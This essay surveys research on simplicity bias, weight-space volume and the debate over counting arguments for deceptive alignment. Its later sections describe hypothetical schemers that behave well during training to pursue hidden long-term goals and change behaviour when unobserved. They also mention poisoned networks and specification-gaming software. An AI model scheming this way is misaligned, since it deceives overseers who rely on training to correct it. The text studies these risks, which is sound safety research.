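If every function were equally likely, and complexity could be measured perfectly, only about one draw in a thousand would be ten or more bits below the maximum complexity. Random networks produce simple functions far more often than that, but they also produce complex ones, which qualifies the idea that random weights mostly compute simple functions. The data then has to rule out functions that don't fit.

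Small changes can also upset the cancellation. If the probability of each function fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level would grow as 2^(0.1K), and functions at a level 100 bits higher would together be 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely. Something similar happens at σ_w = 8. The simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but each has a probability of only about 3 × 10^-14, and random weights mostly compute complex functions.

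The team trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 patterns until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training patterns, and one chosen uniformly at random would, on average, be wrong on half of the test patterns. When the target was simple, the network with σ_w = 1 did much better than the one with σ_w = 8, which tended to learn functions more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both did badly. No bias helps with every possible target, and a bias towards simplicity helps only if the targets that occur in the real world are simple.

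Mingard and colleagues could predict most of the pattern without simulating training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the most accurate functions there would match all m training examples. A function with error rate ε has a chance of (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10 percent of patterns matches all 64 examples with a probability of 0.9^64, or about one in 850. The predictions were close to the results of SGD, which makes the simplicity of random networks a more convincing explanation than disrupted training for the harm done by a wider spread of starting weights.

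Larger networks showed the same trend on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Their errors increased with σ_w and the number of layers, and random networks computed more complex functions when their weights were drawn from a wider distribution. The team could not repeat the full prediction for networks this large.

### What an untrained transformer writes

Tanh networks show that a strong bias towards simplicity isn't guaranteed. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a network produce this bias. They gave networks random weights, fed in the coordinates of points on a square, and plotted the outputs as a greyscale picture. Networks with ReLUs, the neurons that turn negative totals into zero, almost always produced smooth pictures, however many layers they had and however large their weights were. With tanh or sine functions, more layers or larger weights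 made the pictures much busier.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed networks strongly towards simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range, stopped larger weights from making the functions more complex. Multiplying internal signals by each other, as attention does, raised complexity, while adding neurons to a layer made no difference. Teney and colleagues also designed a network with no bias towards smooth pictures, and its random outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but the network was useless in practice.

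Some components of a transformer favor simple functions and others favor complex ones, so its overall bias isn't obvious in advance. Teney and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fresh random weights. Each time, they supplied one random token and let the model add 100 more, always taking the most probable one. The 1,000 sequences compressed well, which indicates that their average complexity was relatively low. Changing the function inside the neurons to a ReLU lowered the complexity further, while tanh and sine raised it, much as in the smaller networks. Goldblum and colleagues had reported the basic finding in 2023. Teney and colleagues suggest that this bias may help explain why trained language models tend to repeat themselves.

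A compressible string of arbitrary tokens is still gibberish, so premise 2 stands. The untrained model in The Grey Matter's illustration may have produced stray letters and digits, rather than a compressible string, because of how the software picked tokens. Picking at random from an untrained model's probabilities produces a jumble, while always taking the most probable token shows how regular the underlying function is.

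These results show that the bias is a property of particular designs rather than of neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues think ReLUs, layer normalisation and residual connections became popular partly because researchers kept the designs that worked. They think these designs worked because real-world data contain many simple patterns. If so, training succeeds partly because researchers spent decades finding suitable architectures by trial and error.

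### When the simplest function is the wrong one

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which a different bias would be better. They used an automatic procedure to design the function inside the neurons. It trained a network with one version of the function, measured accuracy on examples not used in that training round, adjusted the function's shape, and started again with new weights. On image classification, this procedure gained little over ReLUs. When it started from a ReLU, it settled on a smooth variant already in wide use.

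Other tasks gave different results. When networks had to predict the class number of the same pictures as a quantity, so that an answer of 6.8 counted as a 7, the new activation functions did clearly better than ReLUs, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tables, where a small change such as a different day of the week can alter the answer abruptly, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with redesigned neurons did as well as the trees.

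A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to learn a different rule from the one its developers intended. In the 2024 study, Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits next to a band of colour. Both the digit and the strength of the colour matched the label in these images, so a network could use either one. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias were best at reading the digit.

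*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that people should expect such shortcuts on hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve the problems that interest machine learning researchers, so a very simple solution that appears to work probably relies on superficial features of the training data. This is a reason for caution about human text too, because a simple function may predict the text very well in training and still fail to predict what people would write in new situations.

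It is also uncertain how far results from small classifiers apply to large language models. Mingard and colleagues (2025) write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from further biases that the optimiser introduces. Random weights may therefore be a poorer guide to what those models learn than to what a network with seven inputs learns.

Even a strong bias towards simple functions would not determine how a network computes them. A network that computes f may work nothing like the shortest program for f, just as the two networks that drew the same skull differed inside. Two networks that predict human text identically have the same K(f), even if one works much as a person does and the other doesn't. Both contribute to the same P(f), so we can't work out from P(f) how much of that volume comes from each kind of network.

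## 2020 to 2026: How much of weight space holds working networks

Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with a mathematical approximation of random draws. Other researchers have since tried to measure volumes in the weight space of real networks, mostly to test the volume hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. If so, almost any method that reaches a low training loss should usually produce a network that generalises. The rival view is that networks that generalise are rare even among those that fit the data, and that gradient descent favours them.

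The odds formula for human-like and other fluent networks also applies to networks that generalise and networks that don't. According to the volume hypothesis, deep learning succeeds because of the ratio of volumes, while the rival view is that it succeeds because of the ratio of t, which is how strongly training favours a type of network beyond the effect of its volume.

### Poisoned networks

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, which they presented at a workshop in 2020, began by checking that bad solutions exist. They trained networks on a "poisoned" loss:

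L(θ) = (1 − β) × [average of −ln p over training examples] + β × [average of −ln(1 − p) over poison examples]

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and β is the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set, a separate collection of examples of the same kind. The first part falls when the network classifies its training examples correctly, and the second falls when it classifies the poison examples wrongly. A large enough network can do both, so it fits its training data and fails on new examples.

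On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network scored 97.1 percent on test pictures and a poisoned one scored 28.2 percent. Both had the same architecture, starting weights and settings, and both classified every training picture correctly. On a toy task with two classes of points, ordinary SGD reached a test accuracy of 98.5 percent. Huang and colleagues then started poisoned training from many points along SGD's path. Close to each one they found networks that SGD had passed by, which fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new points, where guessing would score 50.

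SGD alone can't explain why neural networks generalise. The team used it to train a linear model with 298,369 weights on CIFAR-10, which fit the training pictures perfectly but scored only 49 percent on the test pictures. A neural network with slightly fewer weights scored 92 percent. The team also trained another neural network with 13 methods, two of which do not follow the gradient, and every version generalised far better than the linear model.

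Huang and colleagues proposed that good solutions sit in much larger basins. They defined a basin as the region around a solution where the loss stays below 0.1. To measure one, they moved away from the solution in 3,000 random directions, noted the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1, and calculated

V = ω_n × average of r^n

where n is the number of weights and ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Raising r to the power of n turns small differences in width into enormous differences in volume. If one basin is 10 percent wider than another in every direction, it has 1.21 times the area in two dimensions, but about 10 to the power of 41,000 times the volume in a million dimensions. The poisoned solutions turned out to have significantly smaller basins, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) recounts.

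Fan and colleagues also point out that this method counts only the part of a basin reachable by a straight line from its centre, so it underestimates basins that bend. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the size of individual basins doesn't determine the total volume of each kind of solution. If there were 10 to the power of 50,000 bad basins for every good one, the bad ones would fill more of the space even if each were 10 to the power of 41,000 times smaller than a good one. Comparing the totals requires sampling from the whole space.

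### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a method they named guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022). A program draws all the weights at random, repeating until the network classifies every training example correctly. The method uses no gradients, so if the accepted networks generalise, it must be because such networks fill much of the volume of weights that fit the training data. They reported that these networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD to the same training loss, after adjusting for the scale of the weights. They concluded that generalisation comes mostly from the architecture and that SGD's own bias is secondary.

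The method is extremely slow because a function chosen at random has one chance in 65,536 of matching 16 binary labels, and one in 4.3 billion of matching 32. The experiments therefore used a few dozen pictures at most.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage by using larger starting weights than developers normally do. They produced 2,000 small image networks with each method, using 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' work, the SGD networks classified an average of 83.6 percent of new pictures correctly and the guess-and-check networks 82.8 percent. With the usual smaller starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3 percent, while guess-and-check did about as well as before.

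The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess-and-check because these networks use ReLUs. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number multiplies the scores of both classes equally, so the network still picks the same class. Scale does affect SGD, because large weights produce large scores, which bring the loss close to zero once every training picture is on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. The slopes are then tiny and the weights barely move, even though the boundary still runs close to some of the pictures. With smaller weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from those pictures.

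Guess-and-check stops at the first network that makes no mistakes, while SGD goes on improving, which could make the comparison unfair. To test this, Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, when its networks had similar losses to the guessed ones, again after adjusting for scale. SGD's networks still did better on new pictures. Peleg and Hein also used guessed networks as starting points for SGD, and it improved almost all of them. They concluded that the best networks fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

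Volume still explains a good deal of the success. A function chosen uniformly at random from all those that match the 16 labels would classify about half of new pictures correctly. Networks with random weights that match the labels classify about 83 percent correctly without gradient descent, and SGD adds 13.5 points. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that volume explains nearly everything, but it also shows that the architecture has a strong bias.

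Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Adding neurons to each layer improved SGD's results but barely changed those of guess-and-check or the probability that random weights fit the data, so the benefit of width must have come from SGD. Adding layers consistently made the guessed networks worse, while SGD's networks got worse or stayed the same, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well in practice when there is more data. Guess-and-check was run on too few pictures to test that case.

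### Counting networks with a method from physics

Physicists have a better way to measure regions that random sampling would almost never hit. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used the physics term entropy for the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training and test result. On a small task with points arranged in spirals, Zhang found that the networks filling the most volume at zero training error had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

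In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to several kinds of task. At the same low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally did as well on new examples as those trained by SGD, or better, which is nearly the reverse of what Peleg and Hein had found. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the layers were 1,000 neurons wide. In the language task, they adjusted only a final part that turns a language model's internal numbers into a single predicted quantity, so they measured the volume of settings for that part, not for a whole language model.

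Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two groups disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. They tested this on networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their basic network has 75,958 weights, so it has 2 to the power of 75,958, or about 10 to the power of 22,866, possible settings. They wanted to know how many of these settings get A training pictures and Q test pictures right. They called this number g(A, Q) and estimated it with Wang-Landau sampling, which physicists Wang and Landau introduced in 2001. It works like this:

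1. Sort the possible results into boxes, one for each combination of A and a narrow range of Q. Start from some setting of the weights, with an estimate of g = 1 for every box, and set a factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and see which box the new network belongs in.
3. If the estimate for the new box is no higher than for the old one, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with probability g(old box)/g(new box), so that a box with ten times the estimate gets one chance in ten.
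4. Multiply the estimate for the current box by f and add one to the count of visits there, whether or not the network changed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every box has had at least, say, 80 percent of the average number of visits. Then reset the counts, replace f with its square root, and continue with finer corrections. Pakman and colleagues stopped after 17 square roots, when f was within about 0.001 percent of 1.

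Suppose one box contains 1,000 times as many settings as another. At first the program lands in the larger box almost every time. Each visit raises the program's estimate of that box's size, which makes the next move into it less likely. The visits even out only when the estimate for the larger box is about 1,000 times the estimate for the smaller one, which is the true ratio. The program can therefore measure the size of a box that random sampling would rarely find.

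To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five mistakes on the training pictures, and split the range of test results among several programs that ran in parallel and sometimes exchanged networks. With 300 or 600 training pictures, each run still took between 274 and 645 hours. They then looked at the networks with no training mistakes and found the test accuracy with the most settings. Guess-and-check would almost always land close to that accuracy, so they compared it with the accuracy of gradient descent. These are the results for the basic network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes:

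| Training pictures | MNIST, random sampling | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random sampling | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, gradient descent's lead shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. Results were broadly similar for a deeper network and a wider one. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias matters most when data is scarce, and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows.

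They also describe an earlier theoretical argument that guess-and-check should improve with more data. Suppose one random draw in a million computes exactly the right function, so the search usually ends within a few million draws. Suppose also that a million of those draws produce functions that are wrong on 10 percent of pictures. With 30 training pictures, each of these functions has a 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, chance of making no mistakes. Around 42,000 would pass, and the search would almost certainly stop at one of them before finding the right function. With 200 pictures, each one's chance falls to 0.9^200, and there is less than one chance in a thousand that any of the million would pass. Simplicity bias makes this possible by giving simple functions enough of the volume for a search to find them.

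The new experiments only partly support the data explanation, though it is plausible and fits Mingard and colleagues' result with 10,000 pictures, where random draws did slightly better than SGD. Random sampling scored lower than gradient descent in every new experiment, so the advantage that Yang and colleagues reported was never reproduced. Between 30 and 300 pictures, the gap narrowed in all 12 comparisons (three networks, two sets of pictures, and gradient descent with and without random batches). Between 300 and 600, it widened in four of them. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks also had only 40 training points, which is hardly a large amount of data.

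The gap also depends on how we measure it. With 30 MNIST pictures, random sampling made 71.5 mistakes per hundred test pictures, 1.7 times gradient descent's 41.3. With 600 pictures it made 25.0, 2.2 times gradient descent's 11.5. Gradient descent's advantage therefore shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio, although on Fashion-MNIST it shrank by both measures. With more data, the networks that fit it also varied less in test accuracy. A network 13.5 points above the most common accuracy could therefore be as rare among 600-picture networks as one 30 points above it among 30-picture networks. We can't tell from the counts, because each covers a range of only about ten points of accuracy.

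Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their moderately sized networks with binary weights differ from the ones people use. Their networks have at most about 152,000 weights and learn to sort small pictures into ten classes. Unlike Peleg and Hein, they found that wider networks also did better under random sampling. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) write that whether the volume hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks is an open question.

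Trained networks can also differ from typical ones that have the same test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some were trained with AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, and others were sampled by volume. After both kinds had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75 percent. So on this task, training ended in an unusual part of the volume, which the first test didn't reveal. A similar difference in motives would be a problem for alignment, though we can't judge from arithmetic networks whether one is likely.

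### The neighbourhood of a trained language model

Pythia-31M has about 400 times as many weights as Pakman and colleagues' basic network, and its output is far more complicated than a choice among ten classes. Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimated only the volume of weight settings around the trained model that behave almost identically to it.

They measured similarity with KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution departs from another, and set the limit at an average of 0.01 nats. At that limit, the altered model gives tokens drawn from the original's predictions about 1 percent less probability, as a geometric average. A setting of the weights belongs to the neighbourhood if the divergence stays below the limit everywhere on the straight line from the trained weights to that setting. The neighbourhood's volume, which they call the local volume, is the probability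 that a draw from the distribution of starting weights would land in it.

The estimator extends Huang and colleagues' method. It picks a random direction, uses repeated halving to find how far the weights can move before the divergence reaches 0.01, and adds up the probability of the starting distribution along that line. It repeats this for many directions and takes a weighted average of the results. For Pythia-31M, Scherlis and Belrose used 1,000 directions and checked the model's predictions on about 11,000 tokens of text.

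A simple average of this kind usually comes out much too low. The same would happen if you estimated the volume of a needle by measuring from its centre in random directions. Almost every measurement would hit the side, and the few directions along its length, which account for much of the volume, would hardly ever come up. In a space with 30 million dimensions, the resulting error can amount to millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced it by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They found those directions using the optimiser Adam's records of how steep the loss has been for each weight.

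They can treat a higher estimate as a better one because large overestimates are very unlikely. The chance of overshooting by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^100. They still do not know how close their best estimate is to the true volume.

As a check, Scherlis and Belrose compared a normal image network of 3.4 million weights with a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the smaller neighbourhood, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The difference appeared even when they used only ordinary training pictures, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. This suggests that volume could reveal something about a network that its outputs in training do not. They hope such methods will eventually help detect hidden unwanted behaviour. However, the poisoned network had the larger neighbourhood for much of its training, and fell below the normal one only after around 30,000 steps.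 The test also depended on having a normal network for comparison.

Pythia-31M's neighbourhood shrank throughout training as the model learned more. By the end, the estimated probability of landing in it was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

### Twelve digits per weight

Dividing 360 million by Pythia-31M's 30,494,720 weights gives 11.8 decimal digits per weight, or 39 bits at about 3.32 bits per digit. Matching the model by luck is therefore about as hard as guessing a 12-digit number for every weight.

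That is surprising, because the model runs with only the 16 bits per weight that EleutherAI provides. Part of the explanation may be that the volume estimate tends to be too low, since a larger volume would require fewer bits.

The starting distribution may explain the rest. The 16-bit format uses the same number of bits for every weight, whether its value is common or rare at the start of training. A draw from a bell curve seldom lands far from the centre, so it is unlikely to match trained weights that have moved far out. In Scherlis and Belrose's formula for the information in a neighbourhood, a weight z standard deviations from the centre adds z²/2 nats, or about 0.72z² bits. At five standard deviations, that is 18 bits, before accounting for how precisely the weight must be set.

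By a rough calculation, a random draw has a 1 in 2^12 or 2^13 chance (12 or 13 bits) of landing on the right 16-bit value for a weight one standard deviation from the centre. To reach 39 bits, the typical weight would have to be about six and a half standard deviations out. If rounding to 16 bits changes the model's predictions by less than the limit, the estimate must be too low unless training moved Pythia-31M's weights that far.

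Reordering neurons hardly changes the odds. Models of this design normally have four times as many neurons in each layer as there are numbers in the list for each token, which would be 4 × 256 = 1,024 here. With that many neurons, each layer would have 4 × 256² weights for attention and 2 × 256 × 1,024 for its neurons, or 786,432 in total. Six layers would then have about 4.7 million weights, which matches the number implied by the model card. A layer of 1,024 neurons can be ordered in about 10 to the power of 2,640 ways, so six layers give about 10 to the power of 16,000 copies that compute the same function. Counting all of them changes the odds from one in 10 to the power of 360,000,000 to one in 10 to the power of 359,984,000. Reordering other parts of the model would add only a few thousand to the exponent of 16,000.

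The limit of 0.01 nats matters somewhat more. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grows roughly as the limit to the power of n/2, where n is the number of weights. Raising the limit a hundredfold, to 1 nat, would therefore multiply the volume by about 10 to the power of 30 million. The odds would still be around one in 10 to the power of 330 million, even though the altered model would give the original's tokens only about 37 percent as much probability on average.

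A related measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how quickly such a region shrinks as the limit tightens. If V(c) is the volume in which the loss is within c of its minimum, then for small c

V(c) ∝ c^λ

and λ is the coefficient. For two weights a and b with a loss of a² + b², the region is a disc with area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is a² alone, b can take any value without changing it. The region is then a strip of width 2√c, and λ is only 1/2. In general λ is at most n/2, and it is lower when the weights can move in some directions without affecting the loss. Researchers use it to measure how complex a network is. Their results for real networks fall below n/2, unlike the growth rate for Pythia-31M. Scherlis and Belrose think their figure differs because they measured KL divergence instead of loss, or because the starting distribution limits how much volume the flat directions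 can add.

A model can still predict new text well despite the huge exponent. Scherlis and Belrose relate volume to compression, arguing that a model is likely to generalise if describing both the model and its remaining errors takes much less space than describing the data directly. Odds of one in 10 to the power of 360 million correspond to a model description of about 1.2 billion bits. Spread over the roughly 300 billion tokens of Pythia-31M's training text, that is 0.004 bits per token. The model saves far more than this by predicting text better than chance, so the length of its description is no obstacle to generalisation. This reasoning applies to new text of the same kind. We can't infer from it how the model computes its predictions or how it would behave on other kinds of text.

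### One neighbourhood among many

The estimate for Pythia-31M covers much less than the share of weight space that produces fluent language. It excludes networks that write equally well but assign different probabilities to the next token. It very probably also excludes the Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues trained from different seeds, since their answers often differed. Even a network with the same predictions is excluded if the straight path to it from the trained network passes through weights that behave differently.

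Fluent networks' total share of weight space equals the number of separate neighbourhoods like this one multiplied by their average volume. Nobody knows that number, and it could be large enough to change the exponent by millions. The figure for one neighbourhood is therefore only an uncertain lower limit on the total. The experiments with untrained transformers are better evidence that fluent networks are rare, because randomly drawn weights produced gibberish. Both kinds of evidence concern draws from the starting distribution. They don't measure how common useful settings are around a pretrained model, where reinforcement training begins.

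Scherlis and Belrose describe what a test of the volume hypothesis would need. They take the logarithm of the odds formula for two regions with equally low training loss, which gives separate terms for volume and t. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the term for t is zero, so training picks among equally good weights purely by their starting probability. They think this version is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent concentrates the weights much faster in steep directions than in flat ones. They favour weaker versions, including one in which the volume term only needs to be larger than the term for t.

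To apply this to human-like and other fluent networks, researchers would first have to identify which networks belong in which group. That was easy for the poisoned networks, because a score on held-out pictures was enough to tell them apart. Researchers would then need an estimate of t and a total volume for each group, and a survey of single neighbourhoods can't supply total volumes.

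## 2022 to 2026: The dispute over counting arguments

A counting argument has the form "there are many more Xs than Ys, so training will probably produce an X." By 2023, people had applied it to minds, plans and settings of the weights. From 2022 onwards, alignment researchers argued most about the version that applies to goals. Many different goals could lead a model to behave well throughout training, but its developers would be happy with very few of them.

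### The coin at the edge of the level

Both sides use the same experiment, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, so going right earned the same reward as looking for the coin. When they moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to go right.

Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Two percent of 100,000 episodes is 2,000, so training included plenty of cases where going right did not lead to the coin.

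This doesn't explain why the agent then learned the intended rule. An astronomical number of other rules fit every training level, including the altered ones, such as collecting the coin in the layouts used in training and going right in all others. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that such rules seem more complicated than looking for the coin. A bias towards simplicity therefore predicts that altering the levels would correct the agent's behaviour, while a count of rules predicts that it would fail. Simplicity also fits the original mistake, if going right is easier to learn than recognising a coin.

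Moving the coin works because the wrong rule then earns less reward. It would not work on a model that had learned what its developers wanted and did it for its own reasons.

### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) argued that training will by default produce a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Others call such a model a schemer. Because a schemer imitates a well-meaning model throughout training, both receive the same rewards, and which one training produces depends on the inductive bias of the training process.

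Hubinger assumed that training would eventually become varied enough to catch mistakes like going right. Every model that still did well would then understand exactly what its developers wanted. To describe the models that remain, he borrowed an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to find out what it commands and do it. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics but obeys because he fears hell.

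In this analogy, there is essentially one Christ, because only one set of values matches God's. There are several Luthers, because different copies and readings of the Bible lead to the same conduct. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything as long as he cares about it in the long term.

To make the comparison more exact, he then treated a model as knowledge of the world, a method of planning and a goal. Success requires much the same knowledge and planning in every model, so the difference in length comes from the goal. A Christ has to contain a full description of what the developers want, a Luther only a description of where to find it, and a Pascal only the simplest possible long-term goal. If these descriptions take 300 bits for a Christ and 20 for a Pascal, and each extra bit halves a model's probability, the Pascal is 2^280, or about 10^84, times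 as likely as the Christ. This advantage grows as the developers' wishes become more complicated.

A schemer also has to work out, each time it acts, that behaving well now serves its own goal. Hubinger counted this as extra computing time rather than extra length, because the model does the reasoning as it runs instead of storing the conclusions in its weights. A bias towards fast computation would therefore favour honest models. He doubted that developers could use such a bias without making models perform worse, because in an experiment with translation models, the smallest models that fit their training data did worst on new text.

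He also made a separate argument about the path that training takes. Early on, a model picks up rough stand-ins for what its developers want, such as going right. Correcting these takes many small steps, each with less benefit than the last. But once the model understands its training, turning a stand-in into a long-term goal gives it a reason to behave perfectly right away, whatever the goal is. This argument doesn't depend on counting goals, so objections to counting don't affect it.

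Hubinger did not claim to know how strongly training favours schemers. If the gap is 10 bits, the odds against an honest model are about 1,000 to 1, and he thought fairly modest changes to training might overcome them. If it is 10,000 bits, the odds are about 10^3,010 to 1. He also guessed that pretraining alone would not produce schemers, because predicting text is a simple objective, but thought training a model to win human approval might.

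This argument depends mostly on the three-part design. Hubinger doubted that real models would be built that way, though he expected the conclusions to generalise. In a network whose planning and goals are mixed together, the developers' wishes may not take up a separate 300 bits that a schemer can leave out.

### The strict and hazy versions

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined these arguments in a long report in 2023. He assumed a model that has goals and understands its situation, and asked which goals it would have. A schemer, in his terms, has goals that extend beyond the episode, which is the stretch of activity that training scores. He set out what he called the strict counting argument:

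1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can have a very wide range of goals and still earn a high reward.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among models that earn a high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably select a schemer.

Carlsmith did not endorse the step from 3 to 4, because he couldn't see how to make sense of it without knowing more about the preferences of SGD. He put more weight on a hazy counting argument, which he admitted was "not especially principled":

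1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue long-term goals.
2. Nobody has given a strong reason why training would avoid all of them.
3. So the possibility deserves substantial weight.

He compared this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, and his town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, we should take seriously the idea that he ate Chinese food.

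Both versions concern which motives training leaves undetermined, and neither is directly about whether a model is human-like. Some commenters on the debate observed that job applicants and politicians often hide their motives to get selected. A schemer could therefore have very human motives.

### The parallel with overfitting

The fullest reply came in February 2024 from Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They put overfitting, which means fitting the training data but failing on new examples, in the place of scheming:

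1. A network needs to compute a fairly specific function to generalise.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. So there are more networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably select a network that overfits.

The conclusion is false, because trained networks usually generalise reasonably well. Belrose and Pope illustrate the size of the error with a network that learned to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999 from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992 training problems and differ only in their answers to the rest.

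They note that the share of these functions that would score above 50 percent on the remaining problems is too small for standard software to compute. It can be estimated by hand. A random function has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any one problem right, and it would have to do so about 50 million times. Allowing for all the different sets of 50 million problems it might get right, the chance is about one in 10 to the power of 185 million, yet the network generalised.

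Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks computed the bad functions, so the explanation cannot be that networks are unable to compute them. The count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can compute more functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, when the starting weights and learning rate are scaled to suit the width.

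This refutes the strict argument as it stands, because reasoning that gives a wildly wrong answer about new sums can't be trusted on other kinds of new situations. But it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. We know from tests that networks generalise, and we can't infer the result of a test for scheming from the analogy alone.

### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we list the outcomes.

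The difficulty is that the probability depends on how we divide the options. If each of the 1,101 restaurants is equally likely, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 1,000 in 1,101, or about 91 percent. If each of the three cuisines is equally likely, it is 33 percent. Similarly, if the coin agent is equally likely to want the coin or the right-hand edge, it has a 50 percent chance of wanting the coin. If we divide the right-hand edge into the wall, the last platform and the point furthest from the start, and treat all four options as equally likely, the chance falls to 25 percent, although nothing about the agent has changed.

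People often defend the principle by pointing to dice. Belrose and Pope reply that dice are equally likely to land on each face because manufacturers make them that way. If we count each angle separately, a die also has countless orientations in which it could come to rest, but it almost never stops balanced on a corner.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to defend the principle of indifference by restricting it to the variables that explain others. On his view, if one thing causes another, we should spread our probabilities evenly over the possible causes and derive the probabilities of the effects from them. Someone could then argue that goals cause behaviour, so we may count goals rather than functions, and the parallel with overfitting fails.

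### Whether models have goals to count

Belrose and Pope respond by arguing against what they call goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside a model that explains its behavior. They defend goal reductionism, the view that a trained model has many behavioral tendencies triggered by different situations, and that a goal is a convenient summary of them. They argue that representing goals in a separate part of the network would be inefficient, because a planner that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. They say training usually gets better results by shaping the whole network for its task.

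Even a clearly separate objective might not produce scheming. They imagine hospital software in which a language model suggests plans for an operation and a classifier picks the plan least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. Searching through more and more plans would turn up ones that happen to score well, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, rather than make the software blackmail the hospital's managers. That is a good reason to doubt that strong optimisation always leads to clever, far-sighted plots, although the software would still do something nobody wanted.

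They also compare alignment pessimists to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since in its pond the two are the same. Belrose and Pope think the distinction doesn't matter as long as the frog behaves suitably in every situation it is likely to meet.

When the coin is moved, the coin agent still goes right instead of finding it, and this matters whether or not we call going right a goal. Carlsmith also thought that reductionism left out how goals can explain behaviour. A person who buys a ticket to New York often does so because they want to go there and have worked out how. If future models plan in the same way, their goals will explain their behaviour just as well. Goal reductionism is therefore a good reason not to count goals as if each model drew one at random, but it leaves open how a model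 will behave in new situations.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Rejecting an argument for scheming can't justify so low a figure, so the figure has to rest on their brief remarks about inductive bias. They point out that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer being watched. They also argue that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs.

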